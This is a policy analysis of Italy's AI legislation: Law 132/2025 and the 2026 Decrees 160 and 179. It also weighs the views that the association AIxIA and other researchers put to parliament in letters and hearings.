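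Whether the final rule resolves his concern depends on who authorises the search. In Italy, "judicial authority" can mean a prosecutor as well as a judge, and the prosecutor directs the investigation for which the police want the camera search. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in an Estonian case about phone records, that a prosecutor in this position is not independent enough to approve access to the data. Italy then changed its rules on phone records to require a judge's approval. The same reasoning should apply to live facial recognition, which can scan thousands of passers-by to find one person.

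### Decree 160: a crime for unsafe AI

A new Article 437-bis of the criminal code covers the safety of high-risk AI, including its training. Libero 24x7's news digest *Ecco nuovo reato in materia di "addestramento" dei sistemi di Ia* describes it as the first general instrument of its kind. The older Article 437 punishes employers who deliberately leave out safety equipment at work. In August, before the decree was final, Troccoli's *Intelligenza artificiale, arrivano i primi reati specifici* (2026) reported prison terms of up to ten years for people who develop, modify or use high-risk systems without adequate safeguards. The new offence comes from Law 132/2025's delegation on unlawful uses of AI. The AI Act does not require it, although Troccoli presents it as part of Italy's application of the Act.

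That delegation outlined the offence. Someone must have failed to adopt or update safety measures when producing, distributing or professionally using AI, and the failure must have caused a concrete danger to life, to safety or to the security of the state. Suppose a company's software sets the dose on hospital drug pumps, and the company keeps selling it uncorrected after its engineers learn that it miscalculates doses for very light patients. Under these criteria, the managers responsible could face trial once patients are in real danger, even if nobody has been hurt. Ignoring a fault that only made the pump's display flicker would not be a crime, because it would not create such a danger.

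Companies have reason to worry about this, because the delegation covers negligence as well as intent. An engineer may fear prison for a mistake in training data that nobody noticed for months. Several limits reduce that risk. The delegation allowed an offence covering every kind of AI, but the government limited it to high-risk systems. The delegation also required the government to consider how much control a person actually had over the system, so a hospital technician who cannot change the pump software should not be held responsible for its design. And Italian criminal law usually punishes negligence much less severely than intent, so an oversight is unlikely to bring a ten-year sentence.

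The limits of the duty are less certain. A crime of omission requires a duty to act, and the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems would supply many of the necessary safety measures. If those rules start only in December 2027, as the Commission proposed for listed uses, judges will have to find the duty elsewhere until then, for example in product safety law or technical standards, which would make it hard for developers to predict what a court will expect.

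Decree 160 also makes companies liable for omitting safety measures and for harmful deepfakes. Studio Cataldi's *Dal rischio algoritmico al reato-presupposto* explains that both offences are now listed in Decree 231 of 2001, which allows companies to be punished for crimes that their managers or staff commit in the company's interest. If an advertising agency's director spreads a faked video of a competitor to win a contract, the agency itself may now face a penalty. Under Decree 231, a company can escape liability if it had already adopted and actually applied a suitable system for preventing that type of crime. Companies that build or use high-risk AI therefore now have a strong reason to document their tests, corrections and decisions.

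### Decree 160: claims for damages

A person who sues for damage must normally prove that the other side broke a duty, that damage occurred and that the breach caused the damage. Causation is especially hard to prove with AI, because the claimant rarely knows how the system reached its result. Under Article 17 of Decree 160, the court presumes that the breach caused the damage.

If a hospital uses diagnostic software without the human oversight that the law requires and a patient's tumour goes unnoticed, the court now presumes that the lack of oversight caused the harm. Previously the patient would have had to show that a doctor who checked the software's result would probably have found the tumour. The hospital can normally rebut such a presumption, perhaps with evidence that the tumour was too small for any doctor to see.

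The patient must still prove the breach itself, and the evidence may be in the hospital's or the software company's files. In 2022 the Commission proposed an EU directive that combined a similar presumption with court orders to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. Article 17 of Law 132 had already made a smaller change by sending all cases about how an AI system works to the ordinary courts, so justices of the peace can no longer hear even the small ones.

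### Decree 179: inspections and fines

Decree 179 sets out the powers of AgID and ACN, which Article 20 named as authorities. The delegation required the government to let the market surveillance authority demand information from companies, including those that have not yet put a system on sale. The authority must also be able to inspect remotely or on site, without warning if necessary, and to check tests of high-risk systems in real conditions. That last power matters for products such as hospital triage tools, which a company may test on patients before selling them.

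The administrative fines follow the ceilings in Article 99 of the AI Act:

- for a banned practice, €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover;
- for most other breaches, €15 million or 3%;
- for false or misleading information to the authorities, €7.5 million or 1%.

The higher figure applies to large companies and the lower one to small and medium-sized firms. A group with a turnover of €2 billion that used a banned social scoring system could be fined up to €140 million. For a firm with a turnover of €4 million, the maximum for the same breach would be €280,000. Both sums are far above the €2,065 maximum that Law 132 set for unlawful text and data mining.

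### Decree 179: training and work

The Consiglio dei Ministri's *Comunicato stampa del CdM n. 177/2026* (2026), the cabinet's press release on the June drafts, calls training the condition that makes the national AI strategy possible. Decree 179 provides €100 million for training teachers, as Zazoom's *Il decreto sull'intelligenza artificiale approda in Gazzetta* (2026) reports. Article 24 forbids new costs, so the money presumably comes from existing funds. The decree also changes the compulsory continuing education of health workers, according to Quotidiano Sanità's *AI. Dal 23 ottobre in vigore il nuovo decreto* (2026).

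Beyond schools and hospitals, the delegation required the government to provide for AI courses run by professional bodies and to allow professionals' fees to reflect the responsibilities and risks that AI brings. It also called for universities to teach about AI and for easier cooperation between researchers and the two national authorities, including in the sandboxes.

The new rules on work strengthen the weak protection that Law 132 gave employees. According to NT+ Lavoro's *Lavoro, nullità per le sanzioni basate sull'uso illegittimo dell'AI*, employers must tell staff about systems that affect decisions, employees can ask how much AI influenced a decision, and a sanction based on the unlawful use of AI is void.

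The right to ask is probably the most useful of these. A warehouse worker who receives a warning for low productivity can ask what part the software played, even if a manager signed the letter. If the employer used the software unlawfully, the warning has no legal effect. The AI Act expressly allows states to adopt rules that protect workers better than its own. The ban on new obligations in Article 3(5) of Law 132 doesn't prevent such rules either, because it refers only to that law and a legislative decree has equal force.

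### What became of the delegation on training data

Article 16 gave the government twelve months to write a comprehensive set of rules on the data, algorithms and mathematical methods used to train AI. The rules were to define the rights and duties of anyone who wants to use such data, algorithms or methods, provide for damages, court orders and penalties, and assign disputes to the specialised business courts. They could not add to the AI Act's obligations in the areas the Act covers.

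The government used this delegation, at least in substance, in a chapter of Decree 179. In the draft sent to parliament, the chapter covered companies' confidential information and technical experience concerning "data, algorithms and mathematical methods", which is the wording of Article 16. According to Studio Cataldi's article, the decree extends trade secret protection to the components used to train algorithms. The commentary on the drafts by Fabiani, Zampone and colleagues (2026), in *Osservatorio 2 2026*, also mentions the specialised business courts. The technical report nevertheless gives the decree's legal basis as Article 24, which does not mention training data.

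Trade-secret protection mainly helps companies that already own valuable data or methods. If an employee leaves a medical AI firm with its labelled scans, the firm can ask a court to stop a competitor from using them. The protection does not help a novelist whose published books were used to train a chatbot, or a person whose photographs a developer copied from a public website, because neither the books nor the photographs are secret. Both people still depend on copyright and data protection law, as they already did under Law 132.

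## What AIxIA and other researchers asked for and how they judged the result

AIxIA is Italy's scholarly association for AI research. Researchers and university professors founded it in 1988, and it connects universities, research centres and companies. According to a press release by AIxIA (2026), the association holds a yearly scientific conference, publishes the journal *Intelligenza Artificiale* and runs working groups on subjects from robotics to language processing. It has no formal role in lawmaking, so it has relied on open letters, parliamentary hearings and its members' contacts with government.

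### The open letter of November 2023

In late 2023 the EU's negotiations on the AI Act were nearly over, but governments still disagreed about foundation models, the large models that other companies build into their products. France, Germany and Italy had just proposed in a joint paper that the makers of these models should follow codes of conduct, at first without sanctions. On 26 November AIxIA and eight other Italian scientific bodies asked the Italian government to support binding rules, in the *Lettera aperta della comunità scientifica per la regolamentazione dei modelli generativi* (2023). They asked it to "continue" working for clear rules, although it had just backed the weaker joint proposal. The individual signatories included AIxIA's two vice-presidents, Davide Bacciu and Chiara Ghidini, the Pisa computer scientists Fosca Giannotti and Dino Pedreschi and, from abroad, Yoshua Bengio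 and Stuart Russell.

Their main argument was that if the AI Act regulated only finished products, small firms would bear all the legal responsibility for faults that only the model's maker could fix. Suppose a company with twelve employees sells software that sorts patients' messages for medical practices, and builds it on a large American model. The company would have to guarantee that the software is reliable and transparent, but it could not inspect the model's training data or correct the model's errors. Binding rules for the model's maker would shift part of that responsibility to the maker and give the company information it could not obtain by itself.

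The signatories rejected voluntary codes and "model cards", short documents in which developers describe a model and its limits, because nobody can penalise a developer for ignoring them. They wrote that experience had amply shown such promises were not enough, but gave no examples. The three governments feared that strict rules would hold back Europe's own model makers. The signatories replied that rules would protect European industry because most of these models came from outside Europe. This argument is convincing for the many firms that buy models, but less so for the few that train them.

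The AI Act largely adopted the approach the signatories wanted. Makers of general-purpose models must give the companies that build on them documentation about what the models can and cannot do, and the Commission can fine makers who break the rules. Codes of practice remain as one way for makers to show that they comply. It is uncertain how much the letter contributed, since the European Parliament had been demanding binding rules for months.

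### The testimony of February 2025

On 12 February 2025 AIxIA testified to a committee of the Chamber of Deputies about bill no. 1940, on AI in e-commerce. This bill was separate from the government's, which was then still in the Senate and later became Law 132. The association's written statement, *Audizione AIxIA sulla Proposta di Legge Nr. 1940* (2025), is by Gianluigi Greco (then AIxIA's president), Andrea Orlandini (then coordinator of its scientific board) and Piero Poccianti (a former president).

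Their first objection was that the bill covered only one sector. They said Italy needed a general law covering research, training, business finance and crimes committed with AI-generated content. The table compares their requests with the law that parliament passed seven months later.

| What AIxIA asked for | What the law contains |
|---|---|
| A general law, continually updated | Rules for many fields, but no timetable for reviewing them |
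| The EU's definitions | The AI Act's definitions, except for "data" |
| No burdens on top of the AI Act | Article 3(5), the "no new obligations" clause, alongside separate duties for professionals and employers |
| More precise rules on crimes such as the misuse of AI-generated content | The deepfake offence |
| Supervision by ACN and AgID, possibly with scientific committees | Both agencies, coordinated by a committee of officials |
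| Support for research and training | Instructions to the government in Article 24, without new money |
| Measures to attract talent from abroad | A tax break for returning AI researchers |

AIxIA therefore got most of what it asked for, at least on paper, but its testimony probably had little influence on this. The government's bill had named ACN and AgID since 2024. Three months before AIxIA did, the European Commission had asked Italy to use the EU's definitions and avoid extra duties. The law's definitions are close to what AIxIA requested because, as Burelli notes, Article 2 also refers to the AI Act for every term it does not define.

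The law's main omission is the scientific committees. Greco and colleagues had suggested that professors and leading researchers could support the two agencies so that supervision kept pace with the technology. The coordination committee in Article 20 has no seat for a scientist, and ACN can consult experts but is not required to. An inspector may need expert help to judge, for example, whether a company tested its tumour detector on enough patients. The AI Act lets states call on an EU panel of independent scientists, but states may have to pay for it, and Italy's agencies received no new money.

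The law's measures on research are modest. Article 22, in the text published by the Senato della Repubblica, makes AI research a qualification for an existing tax break for workers who move back to Italy. This could help persuade a researcher in Zurich to accept a job offer from Milan, but it does not create new research jobs. AIxIA had also wanted the university ministry to have a role in funding innovation, so that basic research would feed into new products. The law's investment fund does little for this, since it excludes universities.

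Greco and colleagues mistakenly told the committee that, since 2 February, the AI Act had provided for penalties on companies whose high-risk systems broke the rules. Only the bans on certain practices and a duty to train staff had started to apply on that date. But Greco and colleagues were right that Italy urgently needed to name the authorities, and it missed the deadline.

### Whether the letter and the testimony conflict

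AIxIA wanted more regulation in 2023 and warned against adding to it in 2025, but the two positions are mostly consistent because the rules would have applied to different groups of companies. The 2023 letter was about the few companies that make large models. Bill 1940 would have required every business that used AI to sell online to publish, among other things, its algorithms' decision processes, training data and validation tests. A shoe shop that rents a chatbot, for example, has none of this information. Both times, AIxIA wanted to protect small firms and preferred common European rules to separate Italian ones.

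The positions on transparency are harder to reconcile. The signatories of 2023 treated unexplained answers and undisclosed training data as defects that justified regulation. In 2025 Greco and colleagues gave the difficulty of explaining some models' decisions as a reason against disclosure. Both statements can be true, but the second alone would excuse both the shoe shop and the makers of large models from disclosure.

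The testimony also takes a different tone from the letter on discrimination. The letter listed bias among the weaknesses of generative models. Fifteen months later, AIxIA said that society produces discrimination and that it is impossible to ask engineers to prevent it. It said technical staff should analyse and reduce the problem, while responsibility should rest on how people design and use services. But even if discrimination comes from society, it doesn't follow that engineers cannot be asked to prevent it. A company can check whether its hiring software rejects equally qualified women more often than men, and the AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to look for this kind of bias in their data.

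### Gianluigi Greco's two roles

Greco, a computer scientist who is now rector of the University of Calabria, became president of AIxIA in January 2022, according to its *Board elections and new appointments* (2022). For much of his presidency, he also chaired a committee of experts that the under-secretary Alessio Butti set up to work on the national AI strategy. Orlandini succeeded him as president in January 2026.

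The day after the Senate's final vote, Butti told Alfieri of the newspaper *Avvenire* (*Lavoro, ricerca e diritti fondamentali*) that the committee had 13 professors and that "a substantial part of their work" had entered the bill. Creatori di Futuro's *La fabbrica AI di San Pietro* also traces the bill to the work of two government commissions, one of them Butti's, and reports that the theologian Paolo Benanti sat on both.

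The committee gave researchers influence before the government had settled its text, which a parliamentary hearing cannot give them. A witness has a few minutes to comment on finished articles, and the majority may already have decided how to vote. Still, Butti did not identify any article that came from the committee, and he had a reason to advertise academic support that day. If the experts asked for research grants, the government did not provide them in this law.

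Greco's position makes AIxIA's testimony weaker as independent evidence. When the association called ACN and AgID a sound choice in February 2025, Greco, its president, was advising the government that had already chosen them. The written statement introduces him only as president of AIxIA and does not mention the government's bill. His advisory role was publicly known, however, and the statement's reasons can be judged on their merits. Greco and colleagues argued that cybersecurity would become central to AI and that AgID knew the public administration. They did not discuss the main objection to both agencies, that bodies under the government may not be able to supervise it.

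AIxIA sometimes departed from official views. In November 2023 it publicly opposed the plan that Italy was supporting in Brussels, and its call for scientific committees went beyond what the government offered.

### Evidence on the bill in May 2025

After the Senate passed the government's bill, two committees of the Chamber held hearings on it. The agenda for 6 May 2025 lists trade unions, the university computing consortium CINECA and the AI observatory of the Politecnico di Milano (Camera dei deputati, 2025). Fernanda Faini, a legal scholar at the online university Pegaso, submitted comments that day (*Osservazioni e proposte*, 2025). Mario Santoro of the National Research Council also gave written evidence in May.

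Andrea Bertolini, of the Sant'Anna School in Pisa, spoke for the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence for Industry. His slides, *Audizione al Parlamento del 6 Maggio 2025* (Bertolini, 2025), started from the view that the AI Act is mainly a product safety law. National law still governs how people use a product after it has passed the European checks. This is a better argument for a national law than the claim that Brussels had left out ethics or defence, because it explains why a lawful product can still be used unlawfully.

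Bertolini's main example was workplace software. Even if a monitoring program meets every European requirement, Italian labour law can forbid an employer to use it on staff laptops when neither the unions nor the labour inspectorate has authorised it. Software that assigns shifts or recommends promotions and dismissals raises the same problem. Bertolini asked which criteria the employer has to follow. Neither the bill nor the final Article 11 specified them, although the decree of October 2026 later let employees ask how far AI had influenced a decision about them.

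AIxIA expected the EU's definitions to prevent uncertainty, but Bertolini thought they caused it because they are broad and generic. His greatest concern was the term "high-risk system", since most duties for companies depend on it. For example, it can be unclear whether a program that only sorts job applications by date is a high-risk hiring tool or a filing system. Italian companies need an answer, but parliament could not provide one by rewriting an EU definition. A separate Italian definition would have left them with two tests to apply, so AIxIA's advice was still the better course.

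He found the bill's copyright provisions consistent with EU law, but objected that they left open how much a human author must contribute and who had to declare the use of AI. The copyright article in the final law still doesn't specify how much a human must contribute, and it doesn't require anyone to declare the use of AI.

He also asked what role the Garante, which had been the most active Italian authority on AI, would have beside the two agencies. Seventeen months later, Decree 179 gave the Garante supervision of the most sensitive fields. Until then, a company developing emotion-recognition software could not know which Italian authority would inspect it.

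Critics similarly called the law as a whole too general, because the real rules would come in the decrees. Butti told Alfieri that this was incorrect, citing the €1 billion investment programme, the two agencies and the references to ethics in the text. The first two are specific but concern money and institutions, and an employer with Bertolini's question would not find an answer in any of the three.

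### AIxIA after the final vote

AIxIA does not appear to have published a judgment on the final law or the 2026 decrees. Its news page from September 2025 to July 2026 covers elections, prizes, seminars, summer schools and the annual conference, but has no entry on Law 132 or the draft decrees. Its document archive, *Download*, includes a 2019 comment on the EU's draft guidelines for ethical AI but no position paper on the law. The archive is weak evidence, since its most recent dated section is from 2022. Individual members may have commented elsewhere.

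Whether AIxIA considers the result satisfactory is unknown. Its testimony of February 2025 does not answer the question, because it dealt with another bill and predated both the Chamber's deletion of the server clause and the release of the decrees. The testimony does show what the association wanted from a law, and some of those requests, such as the scientific committees, are still unmet.

### Teresa Numerico's attack on reform at no cost

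The government sent the draft of Decree 179 to parliament on 3 July 2026, according to the cover letter published by the Camera dei deputati. On 21 July the Chamber's transport committee heard Teresa Numerico, who teaches philosophy of technology at Roma Tre University. Her memorandum, *Audizione informale commissione Trasporti sull'atto del Governo n. 421* (Numerico, 2026), is much more hostile than anything AIxIA had submitted.

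She called the attempt to run sandboxes, training and public protection at practically no cost "a guarantee of failure". She wrote that Italy was deceiving itself if it expected to face the economic power of Silicon Valley in this way. Her best example is secondary schools, which the draft encouraged to teach about AI without giving all of them the staff and resources to do it. A well-equipped school in a rich city would therefore start courses while one without a computer teacher would not, widening the gap between their pupils. Private companies might also offer free material and shape the lessons to suit themselves. She acknowledged that another article provided funds for what the draft called the "educational emergency" of social media and AI.

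Numerico also wanted one independent agency instead of AgID and ACN. She expected their similar powers to cause disputes over responsibility, which companies would exploit in court. The risk is real, because if a certified medical device turns out to be unsafe, AgID may have to examine the body that certified it while ACN examines the device. But she overstated her case. She wrote that the AI Act provides for a single agency, although it allows several, and she treated the two jobs as impossible to separate, although approving a testing laboratory is different work from inspecting a hospital's software.

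Her proposal for the sandboxes is more practical. The draft centred them on the authorities and the companies that supply AI, and offered no pay to those who help manage them. Numerico feared that firms would use them to lobby officials to accept their products. She wanted unions, patients' associations and consumer groups to take part. In a trial of loan software, for instance, people who need credit could point out that the program penalises irregular income, which a bank might regard as a sensible precaution. The AI Act lets authorities involve other organisations, but money might be an obstacle, since a patients' group can't spare an employee for six months as easily as a large bank can.

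She questioned the article that gives employees a right to an explanation of decisions made with AI. She thought employers should not use data collected for running the business to discipline or dismiss anyone. This would change Italian law, which has allowed such use since 2015 if employers inform their staff and respect data protection rules. She also asked why the draft gave this right only to workers, when software also affects people who apply for welfare, loans or insurance. The AI Act partly fills that gap with a right to an explanation of many decisions based on high-risk systems.

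Numerico's deepest objection is that no answer is mathematically best when people's interests conflict, which limits what an algorithm can decide. She drew this conclusion from a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950. It proves that, with three or more options, no voting rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking while meeting a few basic conditions of fairness. She also cited research by the computer scientist Sanmay Das on services for homeless people. A city with too few places must choose which group to help first, and whether to aim for short-term or long-term benefits. An algorithm can make that choice visible, but a politician should make it and be accountable for it.

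The theorem doesn't support everything she concluded from it. It applies to committees of people as much as to software, so it gives no reason to prefer one to the other. It also doesn't rule out using software for narrower questions, such as how likely a family is to lose its home within a year. Her conclusion about responsibility holds without the theorem, because someone has to choose what the software should aim for.

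On 29 July, eight days after Numerico spoke, the Chamber's committees approved the draft with observations. According to the builders' association ANCE, these emphasised several themes from its own evidence, which had called for practical help for small firms. The government could not have met Numerico's two main demands in the decree because Law 132 had already settled both points, but it was free to give unions and patients a place in the sandboxes.
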